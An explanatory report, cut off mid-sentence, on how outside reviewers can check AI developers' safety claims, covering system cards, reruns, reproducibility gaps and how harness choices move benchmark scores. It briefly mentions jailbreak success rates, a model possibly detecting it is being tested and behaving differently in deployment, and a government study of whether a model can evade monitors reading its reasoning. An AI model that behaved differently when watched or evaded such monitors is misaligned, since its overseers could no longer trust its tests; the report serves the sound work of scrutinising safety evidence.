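# Safety evidence for AI models that an outside reviewer can check

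## What does it mean to check a safety claim from outside?

Before releasing a new model, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test it for dangerous abilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer system. They then publish some of the results, along with a judgment that the model is safe enough to release. People outside the company often cannot easily tell whether that judgment is right, because they lack the test questions, the model's answers or the version of the model that was tested.

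A *developer* is a company that builds AI models, and a *reviewer* is anyone outside the company who tries to check its claims. A reviewer may be a reader who has only the public documents or an outside evaluator who works on site at the company. A *safety claim* is a statement that a model falls below some level of danger, has adequate safeguards or is fit for release. Evidence for a safety claim is *checkable* if, were the claim false, a reviewer could use the evidence to find that out.

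### From a test to a release decision

Developers usually begin by setting a *threshold*, a level of dangerous capability at which they promise to add safeguards or hold a model back. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, has two such levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and for a Critical model it requires safeguards during development as well. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has comparable thresholds, including one for models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons.

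Nobody can safely measure that kind of help directly, so developers instead use *evaluations*, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Each evaluation has its own questions or tasks, procedure and scoring. The *harness* is the software and settings used to give the model a test, extract its answers and score them. In tests of agents, the harness includes a *scaffold*, a program around the model that lets it use tools and work in many steps. *Elicitation* is the tester's effort to draw out the model's best performance through prompting, tools, computing budget or further training. A tester who puts in too little effort will underestimate what the model can do.

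OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI drew safety conclusions from tests of a model released in September 2026. OpenAI supposes that hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main things a novice would lack when trying to make a known biological weapon, so it ran four tests of laboratory troubleshooting and set an "indicative threshold" for each, based on how human experts perform. In one of them, an open-ended version of a test called ProtocolQA, the model reads about 108 laboratory procedures that contain an error and has to explain how to fix them. OpenAI gave the same test to 19 scientists with doctorates and set the threshold at their 80th percentile, 54%. Astra scored 41.36%. OpenAI judged that Astra exceeded the thresholds on the other three tests, and decided as a precaution to treat the model as High in biology and chemistry. It used four further tests, on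 predicting how proteins and viruses behave, to assess whether the model reached the Critical level. Astra fell below the threshold on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical. This is an *inability argument*, meaning an argument that the model is safe in some respect because it cannot do the harmful thing.

Results like these appear in a *model report*, also called a system card or model card, which a developer publishes with a model. A *risk report* is a longer argument that the risk from a developer's models is acceptable, and parts of it are often withheld from the public. Anthropic plans to publish one every three to six months, covering its deployed models and some that it uses only internally. A *safety case* is a more formal, structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who weigh the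 evidence work for the company that wants to release the model. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders recommends the safeguards.

### Scores and safety claims

Two days before it published the system card, OpenAI reported in the announcement *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also says it believes that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". This last statement is a safety claim, whereas the refusal rates are descriptive statements that record what happened on a test.

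If every jailbreak attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried twenty times would have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.915²⁰) of getting through at least once. The true risk may be far lower, because real attempts are not independent, OpenAI deliberately chose difficult prompts, and it has further layers of defense behind the model's own refusals. But anyone who wants to get from 91.5% to "sufficiently" has to make assumptions about those layers, about how persistent attackers are, and about how much damage one success would do, so the safety claim could be wrong even if the percentage is exactly right.

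*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule for telling safety claims from descriptive figures in research papers. A claim counts as a safety claim, or "normative" in their terms, if the abstract, conclusion or policy implications use it to argue for a deployment decision, or to argue that a model is above or below a threshold or that a safeguard is adequate. Figures that nobody uses in this way are descriptive. Vishwarupe and colleagues also list five types of claim and the material a reviewer would need for each.

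| Type of claim | Example, paraphrased | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on HarmBench, a public test | Prompts, instructions for the judge that grades the answers, model version, scoring rubric |
| Alignment reduction | Training on human feedback cut toxic outputs by 80% against the base model | Training settings, reward model, evaluation software, the base model |
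| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no added help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons above the threshold | Test protocol, the threshold and the reason for it, scope of the test set |
| Controllability | Training on written principles makes the model refuse 99% of jailbreak variants | Jailbreak prompts, text of the principles, rubric, model version |
| Risk-card summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope and method of the evaluation, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria |

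Three of the five examples are bare percentages, which are descriptive under the paper's own rule. "Refuses 94%" becomes a safety claim only when someone adds "and is therefore adequately safeguarded". The list is still a useful inventory of the material developers base their safety claims on, which varies a good deal from row to row. To check a refusal rate, a reviewer mostly needs files. To check that training reduced toxic output, a reviewer needs the model from before and after the training, along with the reward model, a second model that scores answers during training. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that developers almost never release reward models. To check red-team and risk-card summaries, a reviewer needs to know why the threshold lies where it does and what qualified the raters to judge. Developers almost never publish the rationale for a red-team threshold either, although claims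 of this type are among the most influential in release decisions.

### Five ways of checking

With the raw answers and grades, a reviewer can *recompute* the published figure. This catches arithmetic errors and, usually more interesting, choices about scoring. One of the biology tests in the OpenAI card has 60 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that people gain only through laboratory work, with a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, or 38 correct answers. But it also refused many questions or answered them only in part, and when OpenAI counted those as successes, the score rose to 90.00%, or 54 out of 60. A reviewer who excluded the 16 disputed questions would get 38 out of 44, about 86%. The scoring choice therefore determines whether the model is above the threshold, and on the unadjusted scores Astra passes two of the four High tests instead of three. OpenAI published both figures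 and relied on the higher, more cautious one. If it had published only 63.33%, a reader without the raw results could not have discovered that the outcome depended on how refusals and partial answers were scored.

To *rerun* a test is to give the same model the same questions with the same harness. A reviewer who does this can catch faults in how the developer ran the test, such as a wrong setting or a lucky run. In September 2026, nineteen days after publication, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations. Recomputing the average from the misconfigured runs would probably have given the same wrong number. A rerun can't catch flaws in the questions themselves, because it uses the same questions.

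To *replicate* a finding, a reviewer has to measure the same ability with a different test. OpenAI did this itself for hacking. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of these flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled another known flaw and used that to break in. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor. Memory may have contributed to the perfect score, but the conclusion that Astra is far more capable at this work still holds. Replication is harder to interpret when two tests disagree, because the reviewer must first find out which one is at fault.

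A reviewer can also *inspect the reasoning* that leads from results to claim, which catches bad inferences from good data without a new test. Someone with laboratory experience might dispute OpenAI's hypothesis about what holds novices back, or doubt that the 80th percentile of 19 scientists marks a dangerous level of skill. A threshold could be wrong even if every score is accurate. For three of the four tests at the Critical level, OpenAI says that setting a threshold is difficult and that its approach, which drew on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, is preliminary.

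Finally, the reviewer can *confirm that the tested model is the deployed one*. Developers test training checkpoints (saved intermediate versions), launch candidates, versions with refusals relaxed and full production systems, and Vishwarupe and colleagues want authors to state which. An early checkpoint may be weaker than the model customers get, so testing it can understate the risk. A version without safeguards will look more dangerous than the product, though it may be a fair guide to what a successful attacker could reach. For this reason, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested pre-release checkpoints of Astra with the production safeguard classifiers switched off. A developer's statement about versions helps, but to confirm it the reviewer needs something like a checkpoint hash (a digital fingerprint computed from the model file) and a way to compare it with the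 system in use. Even if the versions match, the model may be able to detect that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*, and behave differently in deployment.

### What would show the claim to be false?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific hypothesis has to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against it. For a safety claim to meet this standard in practice, someone must have said what result would refute it, and a reviewer must be able to obtain that result if it exists. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to name the results that would have changed their conclusion and to say whether they registered them in advance. Advance registration matters because a developer that sets its threshold after seeing the score can always choose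 one that supports the conclusion it prefers.

OpenAI says its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, but *Path to Astra* names no result that would have shown them to be insufficient. A reviewer who found a new jailbreak could not say whether it refuted the claim or fell within what OpenAI was prepared to tolerate. The conclusion that Astra is not Critical in biology is easier to evaluate because OpenAI gives a number for each of the four tests, and a reader can see which scores would have undermined the argument. However, only a reviewer to whom OpenAI grants access could repeat the work, because three of the tests use unpublished laboratory data and some of the reported results come from a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse dangerous requests.

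Suppose a developer writes: "Extensive testing found that our model gives no meaningful help in making biological weapons." The sentence is reassuring, and a reviewer can do nothing with it. A checkable version might run as follows:

> A non-refusing version of the released model scored below 54% on the open-ended ProtocolQA test in each of five runs. Before testing, we told a named outside laboratory that we would add safeguards if the model scored 54% or more. That laboratory has the questions, grading instructions and model access it needs to repeat the test.

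A reader now knows what would refute the claim and who could check it. The new version is also much narrower, since it covers only the repair of faulty laboratory procedures, not weapons. To support the original sentence, the developer would also have to argue that a model that fails this test could not help a would-be attacker in some other way, and a reviewer could then inspect that argument too.

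### Where the reviewer stands

A reviewer's access determines how many of the five checks they can carry out. A *public reader* has the published documents and, after release, the product. With these, they can inspect any reasoning the developer has published and rerun public tests on the public version of the model, but they can rarely do more. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information seldom includes the precise conditions of a test or lets a reader tell whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Some dangerous systems may also never reach the public, because developers use them only internally.

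A *confidential reader* sees unpublished material under a duty of secrecy. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers receive the risk report redacted only where the law or the protection of Anthropic's legal rights requires it. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on the quality of the reasoning, any disagreements and whether the public redactions are reasonable. The policy requires this review when a report covers a model above Anthropic's threshold for automated research and the public version is so heavily redacted that a reader "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". A confidential reader can inspect the full argument and may then give an *attestation*, a signed statement about evidence that the public may not see. But this reader still relies on what the company wrote down, and cannot tell a mistaken score from a correct one without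 the raw results.

An *evaluator inside the company* tests the developer's own models, examines its records and talks to its staff, and with wide enough access could do all five kinds of checking. Brundage and colleagues reserve the word "audit" for work of this depth, and they rank audits on four levels by how much the auditor must take on trust. At the top level, an auditor could rule out deliberate deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible and place the best current practice at the lowest. Limited time can also restrict an evaluator with privileged access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, studied whether Astra could evade the monitors that read its reasoning, and could examine raw reasoning that developers do not normally show. According to OpenAI's card, the institute had limited testing time, could not complete its tests of the model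 working as an agent, and made no claim about whether monitoring of Astra works overall.

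## What happens when outsiders try to reproduce published results?

Outsiders usually cannot repeat a published test exactly, because developers seldom release everything needed to do so. If outsiders run the closest test they can, their score may differ a good deal from the developer's, and it is often hard to say why.

### How many claims come with enough evidence?

Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, an analysis for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and from 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford project that runs the same public tests on many models. The three-point grading scale measures how well the disclosed evidence supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. It is aligned with policy from the OECD, an intergovernmental body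 that publishes principles for AI.

Mahule rated 38.1% of the claims well supported, 20.1% unsubstantiated, and the other 42% or so in between. Safety claims did worst, with only 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. Mahule repeatedly resampled the claims to get an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% around the 38.1% figure. This interval accounts for chance in which claims were sampled, but not for disagreement about how to grade them. Most models on Hugging Face have downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so the result may not apply to the system cards of companies that keep their weights private.

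In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 model creators. A reader could validate 21% of them, or about 13 claims, using only the information released with each claim. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test, and lack of access to the underlying material. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and 61 claims is a small sample.

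In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale, with a database of about 102,000 public test results for 5,816 models. They looked for the most basic settings needed to rerun a test, such as the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, and the maximum length of an answer. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the roughly 50,000 combinations of model, test and metric. For tests of agents, no entry included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run.

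In 180 cases, the database had results from both a developer and an outsider for the same model and test. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Some of these gaps may come from the database, which relies partly on automatic conversion and copying from leaderboards and could lack settings that a developer published elsewhere.

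Reuel and colleagues also found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-test pairs, so there was nothing to compare it with. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups. But among all pairs with more than one reporting party, only 7.2% differed by that much. The mismatch rate therefore depends heavily on which results count as comparable. The 5% cutoff also doesn't account for chance, which can easily move a score that far on a small test.

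The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives each company one point for each of 100 things it might disclose about building, testing and distributing its main model. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies, which averaged 40.69. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The average had been 58 a year earlier, but it fell partly because the scoring changed: 55 of the 100 items are new, and only 9 stayed the same. Companies also cooperated less. Seven submitted reports in 2025, down from 14 in 2024, although the researchers contacted more companies in 2025.

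A few of the individual items are more useful than the average for judging safety evidence. To get a point for reproducibility, a company had to publish both the code and the prompts for its tests.

| What the company tested | Companies that published results | Companies that published code and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 12 of 13 | 2 (AI21 Labs and IBM) |
| Risks | 4 of 13 | 1 (IBM) |
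| How well safeguards work | 3 of 13 | 0 |

Wan and colleagues suggest that the first two rows differ for commercial reasons, because good capability scores help sell a model, while published risks may expose a company to lawsuits. The index assessed models from around early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so it may not describe what those companies disclose now. The index also gives no credit for letting a reviewer rerun a test in confidence.

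### OpenAI's o3 and the FrontierMath test

The best-known rerun of a developer's headline score tested OpenAI's o3 model on mathematics. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly secret math problems. No other model had solved more than about 2%. Epoch AI, the research institute that created FrontierMath, tested o3 after its public release in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

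A 15-point gap is too large to be due to chance. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* problems, the standard error (how far the score tends to stray by chance) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 3 points for OpenAI's result and 2 points for Epoch AI's. Epoch AI suggests in its notes on the test, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, that OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold, given the model more computing power, or tested it on different problems. It does not estimate how much each contributed.

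OpenAI used an early set of 180 problems, and Epoch AI used a later set of 290. A score of one quarter on the early set is 45 problems. If the later set includes the earlier one, OpenAI's version of o3 would have scored at least 45 out of 290, or about 16%, even if it failed all 110 added problems. The change of problems could therefore account for at most nine or ten of the 15 points, and probably accounts for far fewer, since the model is unlikely to have failed all the added problems.

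The effects of the model version and the computing budget are harder to separate. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said when announcing the score that it came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a great deal of computing power on each answer. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, so the budget probably explains much of the gap. But the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 on its own puzzles before the release, said that the public o3 was a different model and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. To tell the two causes apart, someone would have to run both models on the same problems with the same budget, and only OpenAI has the December model.

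A similar gap for o3-mini, a smaller model, came up in the discussion around the essay *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. OpenAI reported 32% with tools, and Epoch AI got 11%. The same calculation gives a minimum score of about 20% on the larger set, so a change of problems cannot fully explain this gap either.

OpenAI's 25% figure may well have been accurate for its own test, but it was a poor guide to the product, and nobody outside the company could have repeated the test.

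### Other reasons why a rerun can fail

Developers and test makers keep questions secret so that the answers don't end up in training data, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Before Epoch AI revised FrontierMath in June 2026, the benchmark had 350 problems, 12 of them public. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the revision corrected 135 problems and removed 12 others, 42% of the total. Almost nobody outside Epoch AI could have noticed the errors. OpenAI was an exception because it had commissioned 300 of the problems and could see the solutions to all but 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that in safety testing, developers typically withhold the prompts behind their refusal rates, their jailbreak prompts, and the instructions they gave to raters.

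A public test is not much help to outsiders if the developer has altered it. ProtocolQA, the laboratory troubleshooting test that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, began as a multiple-choice test from the research organization FutureHouse. For its report on o3, OpenAI made the questions open-ended so that the test would be "harder and more realistic". The change makes sense, since a model might recognize the right fix in a list without being able to think of it. But an outsider who ran FutureHouse's version would get a score that could neither confirm nor contradict OpenAI's. To repeat OpenAI's test, they would need the reworded questions and the rule for grading written answers. McCaslin and colleagues cite ProtocolQA as an example of a change that may improve a test but that outsiders cannot follow unless the developer documents it well. Their reporting standard includes who or what graded the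 answers and, if a model did, whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts or other automatic graders.

Sometimes the public never gets access to the model that produced a published score. In 2025 a Google model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Google then released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which it called a "variation" of that model. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes tests of the released version, which researchers ran by hand in Google's app because they could not connect their own test software to the model. In the app, the model could run code and search the web. No score from these tests could have shown whether the original model had reached the gold-medal standard.

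A released model may change while its name stays the same. Reuel and colleagues point out that one model can appear in different sources as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Only "gpt-4-0613" identifies a dated version, so someone who reruns a test under one of the other names may be using a later model without knowing it. Six of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) disclosed no protocol for versioning and retiring their models, although all 13 published a log of changes. The lack of a disclosed protocol makes an accidental mismatch more likely, but it is not evidence that any of the six quietly replaced a model. When a company withdraws a version that only it holds, outsiders can no longer rerun tests on that version. Five of the 13 companies released their main model's weights, which lets anyone keep a fixed copy.

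The material that a model uses during a test can change too. If the model searches the live web, a page it finds in one run may be gone by the next. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a partial remedy from Anthropic, which ran one evaluation on a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents so that others could repeat the search under the same conditions.

A model can give different answers under identical settings, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* used 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 to find which problems it could solve at least once. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32 independent runs, and repeated jailbreak attempts raise the chance of success in the same way. A safety test that runs each question only once could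 therefore miss an ability that a user would find by trying repeatedly.

Some of the variation has nothing to do with the model. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 on the 48 secret problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, eight attempts ran into network errors or timeouts, and Epoch AI generally had to count such attempts as wrong. The published score was 2%, or one problem. If Grok had solved those eight problems as well, it would have scored 19%. Nobody expects that it would have, but readers couldn't tell from the score alone that a sixth of the attempts had run into technical problems. Epoch AI also published the number of errors, so readers can make this calculation.

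The company that hosts a model can also affect how precise a rerun is. Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on servers run by Fireworks, an American hosting company, to keep its test problems secret. On public tests, the model did just as well there as on DeepSeek's own servers. But the connection to Fireworks failed so often that Epoch AI tested only a random 100 of the 290 problems, retrying each until it finished. This made the standard error roughly 1.7 times as large as it would have been with all 290.

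### Attempts to reproduce safety results

All the reruns described so far are of mathematics tests. There appear to be few published attempts to rerun a developer's own safety test. The Transparency Index helps explain why. An outsider using only public material could have exactly repeated IBM's risk tests, but none of the 13 companies' other tests of risks or safeguards.

Outsiders run public safety tests on released models. In the database that Reuel and colleagues built, developers were the only source of results far less often for safety tests (0.8%) than for general tests (12.5%) or tests of agents (15.1%). But an outside score can confirm or contradict a developer's score only if the developer has published one for the same test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that results for the most advanced models on standard tests of responsible AI, such as safety and fairness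 tests, are rarely available. The public tests that outsiders can run overlap very little with the private tests that developers rely on.

Outsiders may be unable to reproduce safety results even when a developer is relatively open. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model, in April 2026 and published a technical report and a risk assessment. The UK AI Security Institute and CETaS, a British research center for security and technology, published their own evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues still conclude that outsiders could not reproduce the claims that mattered for safety, because Anthropic had redacted key sections of its risk report and relied heavily on internal methods. They chose this example because they consider it the most cooperative disclosure now available. The outside evaluations can support or undermine Anthropic's conclusions, but they cannot show whether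 Anthropic scored its own tests correctly.

Longer model reports would solve only part of this problem. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report much more, but they acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not let outsiders replicate every result, because a test may use a model version, scaffold or questions that are private. In those cases, a reviewer also needs access to the private material.

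A reviewer who gets that access must also consider whether an error would make the published score too high or too low. OpenAI's early score for o3 was higher than customers could get from the public model, so testing that weaker model was enough to cast doubt on it. A developer arguing that its model can't do something has the opposite incentive, because a low score supports its claim. A reviewer with a weaker model or a smaller computing budget will tend to get a low score too, and may seem to confirm the developer's result when both have underestimated the model. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would need to get better performance from the model than the developer did.

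## How much can a score change while the model stays the same?

Changing only the test software can move a model's score by a point or two, or by more than 80 points. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, found both when they audited eight public cybersecurity tests with ten models. They write a score as the result of a chain of steps:

score = A(E(I(*m*, P(D))))

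D is the set of questions. P turns each question into a prompt, I runs the model *m* on the prompts, E extracts and grades the answers, and A combines the grades into one number. The model appears only in I, but all four steps belong to the harness, and a choice at any of them can change the result.

### Prompts and worked examples

The prompt template is the fixed wording that the harness puts around every question. In CyberMetric, a test of security knowledge, the template includes a placeholder to show where the answer should go. Gemma-4, an open-weight model from Google, copied the placeholder instead of answering. Two other models returned mostly empty text, and a fourth continued writing the instructions. All four gave valid answers once Berriche and colleagues deleted the placeholder.

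Often no template is clearly the right one. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) tested the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B with and without its chat template, the markers that separate a user's words from the model's. Without the template, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 47.5% on 200 school math problems but rose from 41.5% to 46.0% on 400 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

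Many harnesses also put a few solved examples in the prompt, and the order of these examples can change the score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders, followed by the same 1,000 MMLU questions. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. This experiment shows that order can have a large effect on one model, but it tested only five of the 120 possible orders, so it doesn't show the typical size of the effect.

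### Reading the model's answer

On a multiple-choice test, the harness can let the model write an answer and then search the text for the chosen letter. It can instead use *likelihood scoring*, where it calculates the probability the model assigns to each option and counts the most probable one as the model's answer, without the model writing anything.

On RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 security questions, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% with generated answers and 86.6% with likelihood scoring. Qwen3.6, an open-weight model from Alibaba, scored 85.9% and 59.2%. Qwen3.6 leads by 40 points with generated answers but trails by 27 with likelihood scoring. Berriche and colleagues consider neither method better in general. Such large gaps between the two methods are unusual. The median difference was 2.8 points among the eight models whose scores differed.

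Sometimes one of the methods is broken. Verma scored Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways, three of which gave results between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth gave 21.1%, worse than guessing among four options. That harness looked for the answer letter at the start of the reply, where the chat template did not reliably put it. The same mismatch lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral-7B's by only 1.6, so a harness that works for one model may fail for another.

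If the model writes its answer out, a program has to find it in the text. Verma had Qwen3-8B answer 1,319 school math problems once, then graded the same responses under three extraction rules. Taking the last number in each response gave a score of 90.37%, and taking the number after a special marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign, gave 54.59% because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working.

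Singh found a similar gap between two scoring rules that come with the same standard test program. On 1,000 math problems, the same output from Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.232 under the strict rule and 0.566 under the flexible one. The model tended to write "$18", and the strict rule rejected the dollar sign. Singh's paper is mostly about compressed models, but this model was uncompressed.

More capable models can lose points in this way too. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a linguistics contest for AI systems, lightly cleaning up the answers raised a Claude Opus model's score from 61.0 to 75.1 points. The contest's scoring compares answers by position, so one missing line can misalign all the answers after it. Simpler formats cause fewer problems. *ABCD* (2026) reports that for most models, the main extraction rules could read about 98% of the answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

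The harness must also have a rule for answers it can't read. One task in CTI-Bench, a test on cyber threats, leaves those answers out of the total. Gemma-4 gave two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct, and so scored 100%. If the other 998 count as wrong, the score is 0.2%. Berriche and colleagues standardized a harness across all the tests, and Gemma-4 scored 70.9% with it.

### Token limits

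Harnesses limit how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may produce. In Verma's math test, Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256 and 93.18% with 1,024. The 256-token limit cut off 59% of the answers. A limit of 8 is far too low for a math problem, but some published harnesses set limits that low. SecEval, a security test, allows five tokens, but the service through which Berriche and colleagues used GPT-5.4 requires a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The model still scored 0.3% because the grader happened to find correct letters in the error messages. With a limit of 16, it scored 81.4%.

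Agents need far larger budgets, since they may work for hundreds of steps. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), a model passed 1 of 48 runs on construction tasks with a budget of 115,000 output tokens, and 32 of 62 with twice that budget.

### Scaffolds and tools

The scaffold gives an agent its tools and controls what the model sees of its earlier work and what happens when a step fails. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites leaderboard results for SWE-bench Pro, a test of long software tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with the leaderboard's standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. That 9.5-point difference is almost twice the 4.9-point range among the six leading models under the standard scaffold. But this was not a controlled comparison, and the two scaffolds differ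 in many ways at once.

Zhang and colleagues therefore ran an experiment of their own, testing three models in three harnesses on 100 coding tasks, twice each.

| Harness | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal: no retries or checks | 52.5% | 55.0% | 52.0% |
| Improved: shorter context, retries after tool failures | 56.5% | 58.5% | 59.0% |
| Full: also self-checks and a way to undo mistakes | 65.5% | 63.5% | 60.5% |

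Changing the harness changed each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness changed the score by at most 5. In six of the nine possible comparisons of two models across two harnesses, the models' order reversed. But three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a point, or one success in 200 attempts. Zhang and colleagues had also picked models that were close together on a public leaderboard, so the differences between models were bound to be small.

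Other studies find that scaffolds matter much less. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports testing three open-weight models on 642 tasks in three scaffolds. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variance in success and the choice of scaffold 0.3%, while differences between tasks explained 32%. The scaffold mainly affected token use. One model, Kimi K3, used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) likewise found that success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. Tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% and 77.6% in two public scaffolds on another coding test, compared with 80.9% in the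 developer's own report.

These results are probably compatible. Zhang and colleagues' weakest harness lacked basic features such as retries, while *SWE-Bench Pro V2* compared three complete coding agents. Once a harness has what a model needs for the task, further improvements may mostly save money. Under a tight budget, scores would differ again, because an agent that uses twice as many tokens would run out sooner.

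### Tests of safe behavior

Most of this research measures ability. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether scaffolds also change safety scores, using six leading models and 60,112 graded answers. The four tests covered bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Gringras registered the main design in advance and compared direct questions with three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than a point. One makes the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and the other uses several agents.

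The third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered the score by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, gives them to several copies of the model and merges the replies. It usually dropped the multiple-choice options when splitting questions, so the copies answered open-ended questions instead. Gringras then tested question format separately and found that it changed scores on four of the five tests, mostly by about 5 to 20 points. One model scored 90% on a bias test with answer options and 99% on the same questions without them. The two formats also need different graders, so the gap doesn't show that the model behaved any better.

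Individual models varied widely around the average. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The results also depended on the grading method. If Gringras had identified refusals by searching for keywords instead of using a model as judge, four of five exploratory findings would have been spurious, reversed or exaggerated. A weakness of the study is that Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. The study also covers everyday safety behavior, not dangerous abilities.

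The inference engine, the software that runs the model, can also affect safety results. Verma cites an experiment by Pape and colleagues in which the success rate of jailbreaks changed by 8.9 points when they ran the same weights on different engines.

### Does the order of models survive?

Some safety claims compare models, such as the claim that a new model is no more dangerous than those already available. The choice of harness can change these comparisons because a harness often helps some models more than others. When Berriche and colleagues replaced each test's original harness with their standardized one, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one test. The exception was GPT-5.4, which never moved more than one place.

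In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 configurations that an honest evaluator might use. The configurations differed in the order of the options, the format of the prompt and the scoring method. Gemma4-31b, which led under the reference configuration, scored from 31% to 89% depending on the configuration. Four models came first under at least one configuration, but two of them did so only once each, by one and three questions. The other two shared the remaining 24 first places, usually with leads of about 100 questions or more. The choice between scoring likelihoods and scoring generated answers had the largest effect, and the order of the options had the smallest.

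For agents, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how well different scaffolds agree on the order of models. They analyzed about 30,000 runs from nine tests. With many tasks, their measure approaches

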